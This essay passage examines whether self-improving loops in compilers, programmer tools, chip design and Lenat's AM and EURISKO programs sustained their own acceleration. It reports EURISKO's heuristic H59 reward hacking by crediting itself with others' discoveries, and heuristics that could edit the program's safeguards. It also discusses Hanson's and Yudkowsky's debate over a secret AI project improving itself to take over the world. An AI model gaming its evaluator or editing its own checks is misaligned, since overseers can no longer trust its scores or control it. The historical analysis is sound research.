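A similar fixed point appears in computer science theory. A specialiser is a program that takes a two-input program and a value for its first input, and produces a simpler program that needs only the second. Given a program that computes x^n and the value n = 3, it might produce one that computes x × x × x.

An interpreter has two inputs as well: the text of a program and the data for that program to work on. Futamura, in *Partial Evaluation of Computation Process*, first published in 1971, used this to turn interpreters into compilers automatically. If spec(p, a) stands for the specialiser's output when it receives program p and first input a, the three Futamura projections are:

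- spec(interpreter, program) = a compiled version of the program
- spec(spec, interpreter) = a compiler
- spec(spec, spec) = a compiler generator, which turns any interpreter into a compiler

Each line produces a more powerful kind of tool than the one before, but the sequence ends after three steps, however good the specialiser is. For any input x, the compiler generator outputs spec(spec, x). When x is the specialiser itself, the output is spec(spec, spec), which is the compiler generator again.

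### How fast compilers have improved

Better compilers have therefore had to come mostly from people inventing new optimisations. In 1998 the compiler researcher Todd Proebsting roughly estimated the pace, and *Yannis' Law and Proebsting's law* (2005) reproduces his estimate. He assumed that optimisation makes a typical program four times as fast and that researchers had been working on it for 36 years. That is two doublings, so compiler research doubles the speed of programs every 18 years, a gain of about 4% a year. Hardware was improving at about 60% a year at the time. The estimate became known as Proebsting's law, a joking reference to Moore's law.

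*On Proebsting's Law* (Scott, 2001) tested the law by comparing standard benchmark programs compiled with and without optimisation. Lopes and Regehr reject this method because "unoptimised" has no objective meaning. Scott's compiler, for example, still made some improvements with optimisation turned off.

A better test runs old and new compilers on the same machine. *Changes in optimization performance of gcc over time* (2012) analyses such measurements for nine GCC releases. In a post also titled *On Proebsting's Law*, Kapoulkine (2022) compared two releases of LLVM, GCC's main rival, on a graphics library he had already tuned by hand. *Multi-Language Benchmark Generation via L-Systems* (da Silva, Leite and Pereira, 2025) compares versions of GCC on a large artificial program. *Racket performance improvement over 17 years* (2021) describes running one benchmark on an old and a new version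 of Racket, a descendant of Lisp.

| Test | Comparison | Years | Total speed-up | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott, integer programs | Optimisation off and on | 1955–2000 | 3.3 times | 3% |
| Scott, scientific programs | Optimisation off and on | 1955–2000 | 8.1 times | 5% |
| *Changes in optimization performance of gcc over time*, integer programs | GCC 3.2 to 4.5 | 2003–2010 | 1.05 to 1.07 times | about 1% |
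| Kapoulkine | LLVM 2.7 and 11 | 2010–2020 | 1.1 to 1.2 times | 1–2% |
| da Silva and colleagues, highest standard setting | GCC 5 and 14 | Nine years | 1.4 times | 4% |
| *Racket performance improvement over 17 years* | Racket in 2004 and 2021 | 2004–2021 | 15.7 times | 18% |

All but one of these are close to or below Proebsting's 4%. Racket is the exception because its developers replaced most of the implementation, and a slow starting point probably helped, as with Hart and Levin's compiler. The tests differ too much to establish whether gains have grown or shrunk over the decades, but they show no sign of acceleration.

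Some of the gains come from hardware. SUSE's *Advanced Optimization and New Capabilities of GCC 14* compares GCC 14.2 with GCC 7.5 on a recent AMD processor. Much of the newer version's advantage comes from using wide vector instructions, which process many numbers at once, while the older version uses only narrower ones. Gains also vary widely between tests of the same release. Christina (2025), in *GCC 15*, reports 3–5% for that version on Arm chips. Intel (2025) measured 11% on scientific programs at a common setting, mostly because GCC 15 uses vector instructions in more places.

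Compilers themselves have also become slower. In Kapoulkine's test, LLVM 11 took about twice as long as LLVM 2.7 to produce optimised code, and in da Silva and colleagues' test, compilation time rose by about 42% between GCC 5 and GCC 14. Each new version of GCC normally compiles itself, so it benefits from its own better optimisations, but applying them takes more time than they save. An improvement loop that depended on fast compilation would therefore have slowed down as the compiler got better at optimising code.

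### The benefit to programmers

Proebsting concluded that language researchers might do better to concentrate on programmer productivity. *Yannis's Law* (2003), a reply in the same spirit, estimates how much that productivity has grown. In 1972 the computer scientist David Parnas wrote that a good programmer could build a certain small indexing system within a week or two. *Yannis's Law* argues that by 2003 a good programmer should have needed only an hour or two, which is a 40-fold gain in 31 years, or a doubling about every six years. The 40-fold figure is an estimate for a single exercise, but even if it is several times too high, programmers' productivity rose far more than the speed of their compiled code.

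Better compilers contributed to this, along with faster machines, reusable components and better education. High-level languages save programmers work, but code translated naively from them runs slowly. According to Scott's summary of his views, William Pugh therefore defended optimisation research when it makes such languages efficient enough to use. Benchmarks that run the same old code on every compiler do not measure this benefit. In the Racket test, rewriting the benchmark to use newer language features raised the speed-up from about 16 times to 72 times, even without parallel processing.

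McAllester points out that the choice of language should hardly matter in theory, because anyone can turn a Python program into an assembly program by attaching a Python interpreter written in assembly language, which adds the same length to every program. He argues that the choice matters in practice because searching for a good program is easier in Python. He ends his ladder of languages by asking whether people will eventually just describe programs in informal English. Programmers already do something close to this with the AI systems that write most of the code at some companies.

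Automatic differentiation is a more recent example of such help. Training a neural network requires gradients, which indicate how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* recounts that researchers derived these by hand for each family of models until Theano and later software automated the work. Theano let far more people try out their own ideas, although it didn't design any new networks itself.

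### Engelbart's team at SRI

Better tools help the people who make tools, so there is still a loop, but it runs through human programmers. Douglas Engelbart, whose scheme for organisations put "getting better at getting better" first, tried to make that loop as tight as possible. In a 1962 paper he proposed using computers to improve people's ability to solve problems. He then built up a team at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) to create such tools and use them in its own work.

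The team's main product was NLS, the On-Line System, which let people write, edit and link text on shared screens. *Development of a Multidisplay Time Shared Computer Facility* (1968), one of the team's reports, describes its underlying software. The team had its own programming languages and used a program called Tree Meta to generate the compilers for some of them. It also designed NLS to be as easy as possible to modify. Team members wrote the code and documents for NLS in NLS, so an improvement to the editor could speed up work on the next improvement.

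In 1968 Engelbart demonstrated the system to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. The demonstration included hypertext, video conferencing, and the first public showing of a computer mouse. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

In 2008, Hanson used this history to question whether a small AI project could improve itself so quickly that it took over the world. He imagined a company called UberTool that would find a set of tools that help to improve one another, develop them in private, and emerge able to dominate most industries. He argued that tools often improve one another in cycles, but that the bursts of progress usually run out, and that only three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. Engelbart came closer to the UberTool plan than anyone else that Hanson knew of. He understood early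 what computers could do for toolmakers and had a skilled team working on it for years, but the tools didn't seem to make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools.

Hanson's explanation is that most tools need thousands of small improvements to become effective, not just a few key insights, and that these improvements usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He doubted that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. If he is right, a small group of AI systems working in secret would face the same difficulty.

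Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop left out the most important part, the human brain. A computer might give its users a 10% advantage on certain problems, but the mouse "doesn't run off and write better mice entirely on its own", so every round still needed a great deal of human labour. He suggested that things might have gone differently if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. He ranked the causes of progress by how much depends on them, with the brain's ways of processing information near the top, followed by scientific method and factual knowledge, and then particular tasks such as building a bridge. Engelbart's tools helped with the lower levels but did not change the brain.

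Arithmetic supports him. Suppose a programmer spends 70% of the week working out what to build and 30% typing, compiling and looking things up. Tools that eliminated that 30% would raise output by only 43%, and improving them further would add nothing.

Hanson questioned whether an office worker with modern computer tools was only 10% more productive than one with the tools of 1950, even at making better computer tools. He also saw no reason to count only changes to the mind as recursive, because many innovations let people deliberately change something they previously couldn't, and each one creates new ways to improve everything else. Yudkowsky answered that the part of the gain people could reinvest in better tools was what mattered, not ordinary office productivity. He doubted that computer science would be terribly far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.

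Engelbart's project is a poor test of how far such a loop could go, because its funding ended. The programming estimate supports Hanson on one point, because a 40-fold gain is possible only if at least 97.5% of the original labour disappears, and much of that labour must have been thinking. But a programmer in 2003 could build Parnas's system quickly because languages and libraries already supplied most of its parts. No library supplies the next compiler optimisation, so someone has to invent it, and the slow gains in the table suggest that better tools have not made this much easier.

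## Computers used to design faster computers

Improvements in compilers have made programs faster by only a few per cent a year, but the density of transistors on chips doubled about every two years for decades. Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of transistors per unit area would double every year. He revised the doubling time to two years in 1975, and the trend became known as Moore's law.

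Chip design is also a bootstrapping loop, since engineers design each generation of chips with software that runs on the previous one. In *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), the investor Steve Jurvetson described how people use computers to write better software for design and factory control, which helps them make better computers.

### How software designs a chip

Intel's engineers hand-drew the 2,300 transistors in the company's first microprocessor, the 4004 (1971). Nvidia's Blackwell, an AI chip from 2024, has 208 billion. Someone placing one transistor every second without stopping would need about 6,600 years to lay it out. Chip designers therefore rely on electronic design automation (EDA), a family of programs that turn a written description of a chip into a layout that a factory can print.

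The description is a kind of program. It might contain the line c = a + b, where a and b are 64-digit binary numbers. Logic synthesis turns this line into a list of logic gates (small circuits that compute AND, OR and similar operations) and the connections between them. Many circuits can add two numbers. The simplest passes the carry from one digit to the next, which takes few gates but is slow. Others work out the carries in parallel, which is faster but takes more gates. The synthesis program chooses between them according to the engineers' targets for speed and area, much as a compiler chooses between machine instructions.

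Placement sets each gate's position, and routing then draws the wires. Long wires slow signals and waste power, so connected gates should sit close together. Even 100 gates can fill 100 positions in about 10^158 ways, too many to check, so the software looks for a good layout rather than the best one.

In verification, engineers check that the circuit does what they intended. They can't try every input, because a circuit that takes two 64-digit binary numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and testing a billion a second would take about 10^22 years. They simulate selected cases and use programs that prove mathematically that the gates match the description. They then send the layout to the factory, a step called tape-out. An error that gets through can delay the chip by months, because nobody can rewire a finished chip.

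Chip designs in this loop are selected partly in software and partly by physical testing. Engineers keep a design if its simulated speed, power use and area meet their targets, but it goes into use only if the manufactured chip works.

### The research effort behind Moore's law

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research it took to keep Moore's law going. They split progress into two factors:

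growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Chip density kept growing at about 35% a year, compounded continuously, which doubles it every two years. The estimate of the number of researchers is the semiconductor industry's research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker, so it measures spending rather than headcount. This estimate had grown more than 18-fold since the early 1970s. Since density was still growing at the same rate, research productivity must have fallen to about an eighteenth of its earlier level. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) gives the decline as about 6.8% a year.

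This counts against the idea that the loop sustained itself. Chip designers in the 2010s had far faster computers and better design software than designers had in 1971. If these tools had made up for the growing difficulty of the work, a constant number of researchers could have kept up the pace. Instead, firms kept growth exponential by spending more. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, the research effort of 1971 would have taken about 36 years to produce a doubling that the industry achieved in two.

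The same numbers give a rough estimate of the growth exponent p. At a decline of 6.8% a year, research productivity falls by a factor of 18 in about 43 years, while density doubles about 21 times. Productivity therefore fell by about 13% with each doubling. If that relation holds, a fixed research effort corresponds to a p of about 0.8, which means slower than exponential growth.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that there was never any reason to expect constant effort to produce exponential growth. It counts 25 doublings in chip density since the early 1970s, an increase of about 32 million times, and finds it unsurprising that the next doubling needs many more people than the first. This is a fair objection to the word "harder", but it doesn't support the idea of a self-sustaining loop, which would have to maintain its percentage growth without a rising supply of outside labour.

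Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that each doubling of hardware research has yielded roughly five doublings of computing per dollar. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply a similar ratio, with about 21 doublings of density from just over four doublings of effort. Better chips don't increase the number of human researchers. But if AI systems running on the chips did all the research, one doubling of computing would double the research workforce, which would then produce several more doublings, and growth would be hyperexponential until something else ran short.

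Forethought estimates a roughly 65% chance that this loop would accelerate on its own, setting aside obstacles such as regulation. It also warns that the ratio of five is too high, because it counts all research inputs, including laboratories and equipment, while AI would supply only the thinking. The 18-fold finding is therefore good evidence that the loop of the past half-century depended on human effort, but weak evidence about a loop in which AI replaces that effort.

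### Super-exponential trends

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, looked at a longer record and found that progress had been faster than exponential. They used six measures from a database published in 2006. Two cover storage (data per unit of volume and per dollar), two cover data transmission (speed, and speed relative to cost and distance), and two cover computation (calculations per second, and calculations per second per dollar). Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. The storage data run from punch cards to optical discs, and the computation data from mechanical calculators to supercomputers. Each series includes only record-breaking devices, so it tracks the best performance available at the time.

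Their main curve is equivalent to the law dA/dt = kA^p, with p = 1 − λ, where λ is the curve's shape parameter. In all six series, λ was below zero and the difference was statistically significant, so p was above 1 and doubling times were shrinking towards a singularity. The estimated singularity dates were too uncertain to be useful.

Other curves fitted about as well. Two exponentials joined at a break scored better than the singular curve in five of the six series, even after a penalty for having more parameters. A double exponential, which never reaches infinity, scored slightly worse than the singular curve in four of the six. Nagy and colleagues concluded that they could reject a single exponential but couldn't choose among the rest. The choice matters because a single jump to a faster rate gives no reason to expect another. Nordhaus, in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*,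 found one major break in the trend, around the Second World War.

According to Moravec's *ROBOT* (1998), the computing power that $1,000 could buy rose a thousandfold from 1900 to 1940 and a millionfold from 1940 to 1980, and then grew even faster. *What Next?*, a 1999 paper on research goals for computing, reports that the doubling time fell from seven years to 2.3.

Since then the trend has reversed. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) matched the benchmark scores of ordinary processors (CPUs) to their prices, and did a similar calculation for graphics processors (GPUs), the type most used for AI. The research group Epoch AI has tracked the AI chips companies bought from 2023 to 2025. The table shows how long computing per dollar took to double.

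| Source | Technology | Period | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What Next?* | Before transistors | 1890–1960 | 7 |
| *What Next?* | Discrete electronics | 1955–1985 | 2.3 |
| Moravec | All computers | 1900–1940 | 4 |
| Moravec | All computers | 1940–1980 | 2 |
| Moravec | All computers | 1980–1997 | about 1 |
| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs | 2000–2005 | 1.5 |
| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs | 2005–2015 | 3.4 |
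| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs | 2015–2022 | about 21 |
| Coyle and Hampton | GPUs | 2006–2015 | 2.1 |
| Coyle and Hampton | GPUs | 2015–2022 | 3.7 |
| Epoch AI | AI chips | 2023–2025 | 1.7 |

The 21-year figure exaggerates the slowdown. It averages four benchmarks, one of which got more expensive after 2015, and without that one the doubling time is about eight years. Even so, progress has clearly slowed. Until around 2004, smaller transistors used proportionally less power, so engineers could pack in more of them and run them faster without overheating the chip. Clock speeds stalled when shrinking transistors no longer cut their power use proportionally.

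Specialised AI chips have sped up progress again, though it comes in spurts and is no faster than in the 1990s. Epoch AI found almost no improvement until mid-2024, then roughly a doubling each year as a new generation of Nvidia chips took over. Forethought estimates that the current type of chip technology could improve about another hundredfold, which would take some 11 years at the recent rate.

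Some people still expect the long acceleration to resume. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 forum post, argues that estimates from recent years capture only one type of hardware, and that progress in each type always levels off before the next takes over. The post fitted a double exponential with a doubling time of 0.93 years in 2023 and falling, and roughly forecast a thousandfold gain by 2030. On that curve, computing per dollar should have grown at least 7.8-fold between early 2023 and late 2025, but in Epoch's data it grew 2.5-fold. The gap is wide, although the measures differ, since the post tracks the best price-performance available and Epoch averages over all purchases. A former chip designer who replied to the post had already noticed the slowdown in a list of record prices, where successive hundredfold gains took six, nine and eleven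 years.

Even the earlier acceleration is poor evidence for bootstrapping. Much of it happened before 1960, when engineers designed mechanical calculators and vacuum-tube machines without layout software. The slowdown came later, when design software was better than ever. New physical devices, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, explain the pattern more easily than the use of computers to design computers.

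### Why faster chips didn't shorten the cycle

There is a simple argument that this loop should have ended in a singularity. Suppose doubling the speed of chips takes two years of work, and that the work runs on the latest chips. Each doubling would then take half as long as the last, as in the p = 2 law, and the singularity would come after four years.

The argument fails because computation takes up only part of the two years. Suppose engineers spend six of the 24 months waiting for design software, and thinking, manufacturing and testing take up the other 18. Doubling the speed of the chips shortens the round to 21 months and doubling it again shortens it to 19.5, but no speed-up can bring it below 18. Ord's result shows that such a minimum round length rules out a singularity.

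Even the six months may not shrink, because a chip with twice as many transistors takes at least twice as much computing to place and verify. The extra speed goes into designing a larger chip in the same time.

Faster computers do little to speed up chip manufacturing. A factory prints chips on silicon discs called wafers, and each wafer spends around three months going through hundreds of steps in which machines deposit, expose and etch thin layers of material. Chemistry and optics determine how long these steps take. Engineers then have to test the chips at different temperatures and voltages, looking for faults that the simulations missed. A serious fault can mean correcting the layout and manufacturing the chips again.

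New factories take longer still. Forethought compares three delays: about three months to train a new leading AI model, many months to bring a new chip technology into factories and produce a stock of chips, and years to build a factory. Factories have also become more expensive. Nagy and colleagues cite Jurvetson's estimate that the cost of a chip factory was doubling every three years. AI might shorten some of these delays by finding better construction methods or manufacturing processes, but someone would still have to test them on real equipment.

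### AI in chip design

The best-known use of AI in chip design is Google's AlphaChip, which the company's researchers described in *Nature* in 2021. A neural network places "macros", which are large ready-made blocks such as memories, on a grid one at a time, and a conventional program then fits the small gates around them. Over many attempts, the network learns to raise a score based on the estimated length and crowding of the wires. The researchers reported that in under six hours it produced layouts at least as good as those of human experts. Google has used it on its TPUs, the chips on which it trains and runs neural networks, so a neural network has helped to lay out the hardware for later ones.

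Other specialists dispute how good AlphaChip is. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), in a version from late 2025, reports tests in which a competing method did significantly better than AlphaChip with substantially fewer resources. The competing method was ahead both on the score AlphaChip learns to improve and on the circuit's power, speed and area after routing. According to the paper, no outside group was known to have published a reproduction of the *Nature* results as of November 2025.

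*That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), a reply by AlphaChip's designers to earlier criticism, points out that their code is public and that a second team at Google reproduced the results with the original code and again with its own version. It also objects that the critics skipped pre-training, in which the network practises on other chips first. The later tests largely answer that objection, because they include a version that starts from Google's pre-trained network. Google's use of the method in real products shows that it works well enough to be useful. Whether it beats the best alternatives is much less certain, and a replication inside the same company is weak evidence that it does.

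AI has since moved into other steps. Google's AlphaEvolve, which searches for better programs, has simplified a circuit in a TPU. The large EDA companies now sell AI agents that operate design software for engineers. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) notes that the agents of Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens "all answer to older tools". *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* (Uko, 2026) reports plans for a specialised model that would also work through existing EDA tools. These tools give the agents a demanding selector, because they can reject a circuit that is too slow or computes the wrong answer. Training data are harder to get, because most real designs stay inside the companies that made them, according to Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026).

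Huxiu also claims that AI is cutting the usual chip design cycle from 18–24 months to under a year. Its main example is Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, which OpenAI developed with Broadcom to run AI models rather than train them. OpenAI says that Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and that its own models sped up parts of the work. It also credits close cooperation between its software and hardware engineers, and Broadcom's experience. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* says it is unclear how extensively the companies used AI. Without a comparable project that didn't use AI, nobody can tell how much time the models saved.

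The nine months also cover only part of the project. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team, to tape-out. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had begun testing the chip and planned to start using it for customers later that year. That would be about two and a half years after hiring began.

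Making one design step much faster can therefore barely shorten the round time. If experts take eight weeks to position the macros and AlphaChip takes an afternoon, that step becomes hundreds of times faster. But a project of two and a half years shortens by at most 6%, and by less if other work ran in parallel. If AI had done all nine months of Jalapeño's design work instantly, the project would still have taken about 21 months.

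## AM and EURISKO, programs that invented their own heuristics

An improvement loop that runs entirely inside a computer isn't slowed by manufacturing. In the 1970s Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, began two programs of this kind. AM, short for Automated Mathematician, explored mathematics and earned him his doctorate in 1976. Its successor, EURISKO, could also revise its own methods, and it helped him win a national war-game tournament two years running. Both relied on heuristics, rules of thumb about what is worth trying. Hall considers them the closest that early AI came to a program that keeps learning, but they are also the examples people usually cite as evidence that such programs stall.

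### From sets to prime numbers

*The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1982) describes how AM worked. AM started with 243 heuristics and 115 concepts from set theory, the study of collections of objects. It stored each concept as a frame, a record with about 20 named slots for such things as the concept's definition, examples, generalisations and worth. Most slots began empty, and filling one was a task. AM kept its tasks, about 2,000 at first, on an agenda with the reasons for doing each one. It took up the tasks with the best reasons and ran whichever heuristics were relevant. A heuristic could fill in the slot, add tasks to the agenda or create a new concept.

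AM selected among new concepts using another set of heuristics, rather than a goal or an outside test. These heuristics rated how interesting each concept was. One of them, for example, raised the rating of any operation whose inputs and outputs were the same kind of object.

One of AM's tasks was to find examples of equal sets. A heuristic tested random pairs, and almost none were equal. Because more than 90% of the tests had failed, a second heuristic proposed looking for a looser version of equality. Under AM's definition, two sets were, in effect, equal if their first members matched and the rest of one equaled the rest of the other. A third heuristic loosened this by deleting one of the two conditions. Deleting the condition on the rest produced "has the same first member as". When the condition on first members was deleted instead, the definition checked only that both sets ran out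 of members at the same point, which meant "has the same length as".

A set of three apples and a set of three planets pass the length test because they share the number three. In *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, which draws on interviews with Lenat, Johnson (1984) recounts how AM then went from joining sets to addition, and from addition to multiplication, which it reversed to get the divisors of a number. A heuristic that recommends extreme cases then led it to group numbers with very few divisors. Those with exactly three, such as 4, 9, 25 and 49, were all perfect squares, and their square roots were the numbers with exactly two divisors, the primes.

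AM went on to propose the fundamental theorem of arithmetic, which says that every whole number above 1 factors into primes in only one way. It also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It proved neither, since it worked by finding patterns in examples.

### Why AM stalled

In its longest run, which used an hour of processor time, AM defined about 200 new concepts, roughly half of them reasonable. Johnson reports that the share of good concepts then fell from 62.5% to under 10%, by which point AM was defining things like numbers that are both odd and even.

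Lenat's first explanation was that the heuristics no longer fitted the concepts. To find heuristics for a concept, AM looked at the more general concepts behind it. For twin primes, which are pairs such as 11 and 13, it had to go back through primes, divisors, multiplication and addition to the union of sets before it found any. AM was therefore exploring number theory with heuristics about sets. For instance, it spent time on prime triples and found only 3, 5 and 7, because one of any three numbers spaced two apart is divisible by three.

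Lenat tested this explanation by adding heuristics. When he gave AM concepts from plane geometry, it soon floundered there too, but adding heuristics written for geometry delayed this. According to Johnson, new heuristics slightly raised the share of good concepts. These results support Lenat's explanation, but the gains were small enough to suggest that something else was also wrong. A person also had to write the new heuristics each time.

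### Heuristics that change heuristics

Lenat began EURISKO in 1976 and intended it to write those heuristics itself. He stored each heuristic as a frame, like a mathematical concept, so that heuristics could create, test and modify other heuristics. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) gives several examples.

One rule looks for two slots in a frame that can hold the same type of thing and writes a heuristic that recommends making them equal. The frame for functions has slots for two inputs and the output. From the two inputs, the rule produced the heuristic of giving a function the same input twice, which turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring. Lenat had written that heuristic into AM by hand. From an input and the output, the rule produced the heuristic of looking for values that a function leaves unchanged.

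Another heuristic, R26, produced a better version of itself. R26 applies when a usually dull slot of a concept holds something more interesting than a slot that usually matters. It then makes a new version of the concept with the interesting contents in the more important slot. For example, the exceptions to composite numbers, which are products of smaller numbers, are more interesting than the examples. R26 therefore suggests a new concept with those exceptions as its examples, which leads to the primes.

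A heuristic's frame has one slot for how much time must be available and another for the situations the heuristic might suit. The time slot is usually less interesting, but it mattered more for R26, which was very slow to run. When EURISKO applied R26 to R26, it therefore produced a specialised version that ran only when plenty of processor time was available. The new version's worth rose with use while the original's fell, and EURISKO eventually archived the original. This was a full round of self-improvement in the strict sense, because the program changed the process that made its improvements, but the change was only a small rule about when to skip a slow step.

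### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO became famous for playing Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Each ship has about 50 parameters and a fleet can have up to 100 ships, so nobody can check every design. Lenat explains in *EURISKO*, a 1983 paper on the program, that the designs of the two fleets decide most battles. He had never played the game, but he added 146 concepts to EURISKO by hand to represent it and supplied a starting fleet of 20 large ships, much like the ones most players would bring.

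EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated battles and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules, which guided the next alterations. A battle took between 2 and 30 minutes. Johnson reports about 10,000 battles, and Lenat reports a total of 1,300 hours of computing time. One general rule EURISKO found was that the right choice is nearly always close to an extreme but not at it. The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and fitted with many small weapons. It also included a tiny, agile ship that ordinary enemy ships couldn't hit. That design came from a simulated battle in which a lifeboat, the only survivor on its side, went unharmed round after round.

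At the 1981 tournament, most opponents brought about 20 big ships with one huge gun each. In a typical battle, EURISKO's fleet lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the opponent lost about five, which left 81 ships against 15. After four exchanges, it was 46 against one. The fleet won the tournament, and the organisers changed the rules. In 1982 Lenat won again with a new fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships. He told Johnson that the organisers threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time, so he stopped competing.

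The 1982 win is the better evidence of bootstrapping. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers announced the final rules only a week or so beforehand, which would have been too little time for EURISKO the year before. Most of its general heuristics about the game still held, however. Using the "nearly extreme" rule, for example, it quickly designed a ship with almost no defence that filled a key role in the new fleet. So what EURISKO learned in one search probably shortened the next. But the hand-built concepts were also already in place, and Lenat doesn't report a 1982 search without the old heuristics for comparison.

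Lenat says that EURISKO's discoveries were mostly loopholes in the rules, with little relevance to real naval design. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the number of people to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first such hit still left enough crew.

Lenat estimated that he deserved about 60% of the credit for the 1981 win and EURISKO 40%. Each morning, after EURISKO had run all night, he went through the results, removed heuristics he considered invalid and rewarded those he understood and liked. He wrote that the program came up with all the innovative designs, but that neither of them could have won alone. The loop therefore had two selectors, a simulation that tested fleets within minutes and a person who judged heuristics once a day.

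### Circuits and mathematics

Lenat also used EURISKO to design three-dimensional circuits, with help from James Gibbons, a chip expert at Stanford. About one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting, and the search took around ten times as much computing as Traveller. It produced a compact device that computes the logical functions NAND and OR at the same time. It also produced a tiny memory cell because of a bug that EURISKO had introduced into its own code. The cell would work if someone joined its ends with a half-twist to make a Möbius strip. People shaped this search too, as Gibbons decided early on that the program was working with overly basic components and the team switched it to larger ones.

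A simulation of competing animals came closer to a controlled comparison. Lenat reports that the animals hardly improved when mutations were random but improved quickly when heuristics guided the mutations. For example, EURISKO learned that when one trait changed in a successful animal, another usually changed with it, so it began to alter both together.

Mathematics was the most direct test of EURISKO, because Lenat had built it to supply the heuristics that AM lacked. In about 500 hours, EURISKO considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, including 11 useful heuristics. None of the 11 was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory, so the program didn't solve the problem that had prompted it. Lenat suggests that mathematicians had left few easy discoveries in such old subjects, or that he had organised EURISKO's mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

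### How the loop went wrong

One of EURISKO's first new heuristics, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999, nearly the maximum. Lenat couldn't see what was so good about it. When he monitored it, he found that whenever another heuristic made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. AI researchers now call this reward hacking. It was hard to prevent because heuristics could change any of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard. Lenat finally had to put part of the evaluator in a small body of code that the rest of the program couldn't modify.

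Another new heuristic was to delete all machine-made heuristics, on the grounds that they were terrible. It was itself machine-made, and EURISKO happened to delete it among the first, which stopped the deletions.

EURISKO corrected some mistakes without help. It once tried to generalise a successful heuristic by replacing AND with OR in the conditions that decide whether the heuristic might be relevant. The new version met these conditions much more often but wasn't useful any more often. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the error. After testing them, it permanently adopted the rule against replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions.

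Deeper changes worked less well. Lenat had made the code that chooses tasks and runs heuristics modifiable, but attempts to change it always caused bugs. EURISKO also replaced a general equality test in parts of its own Lisp code with a faster, stricter one. Most of these swaps also caused bugs, but a few improved the program.

### The match between Lisp and mathematics

Lenat came to believe that AM's early success had been partly luck, and he argues this in his EURISKO paper. Lenat and Brown take up the same question in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. AM worked on mathematical ideas indirectly, by editing short pieces of Lisp that tested whether something was an example of a concept. The test for "set of sets", for instance, has two lines, which check that an object is a set and that each of its members is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" in both lines gives a test for "list of lists",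 which is also a sensible concept. Lisp is so close to mathematics that many useful mathematical concepts can be written as short Lisp programs, and a small edit to one often produces another.

As AM built new concepts out of earlier ones, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and simple edits to them rarely produced anything useful. This helps explain why adding heuristics only delayed the collapse.

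Lisp does not suit heuristics in the same way. When Lenat first let heuristics edit one another, the results were terrible, because many of the heuristics had conditions or actions that ran to more than a page of code. Over six years, he and his colleagues split the heuristics into many kinds of small slots, each for one type of condition or action. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three, and edits began to produce good heuristics again. This is much like the modularity that Günter Wagner and Altenberg thought made organisms easier to improve. EURISKO could also define new kinds of slot itself, and it added an average of one for every seven heuristics it found.

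If Lenat is right, a loop like this needs both a good improver and a language for describing its products that changes as they become more complex. Otherwise, useful variants become too rare to find. EURISKO did a little of the work of adapting its language, but people had to do most of it before the program could start.

### The critics and the recovered code

Few outsiders could check any of this. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM as an example of AI research built on large, impressive programs whose theoretical content is unclear. They found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure" and argued that such work is a poor foundation for further research. Lenat agreed with the general complaint. He also acknowledged that AM's 243 published rules corresponded to about 150 in the code, some very large.

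Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success in its behaviour but a methodological failure, because nobody had run follow-up experiments to learn why it succeeded and failed. Haase (1987) observed in *Discovery Systems* that the "automated super-mathematicians" AM had seemed to promise never appeared.

For decades, such experiments on EURISKO were unlikely because Lenat kept its code to himself and later said he had no copy. In 2023, after his death, a programmer found files for AM, EURISKO and Traveller in an archive of Stanford's old computers. White_Flame describes the find in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* and reports that another programmer got EURISKO running "with almost no changes". That version is public as seveno4's *EURISKO* and runs on a revived version of the original Lisp system.

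The recovered code shows that EURISKO was a real, working program, which some people had doubted. It hasn't settled how much the program could do without Lenat. Nobody seems to have used it to reproduce the tournament fleets or the circuits. The tournament runs took place on Xerox machines, so the Stanford files may not contain the version that won.

### The "bootstrap fallacy"

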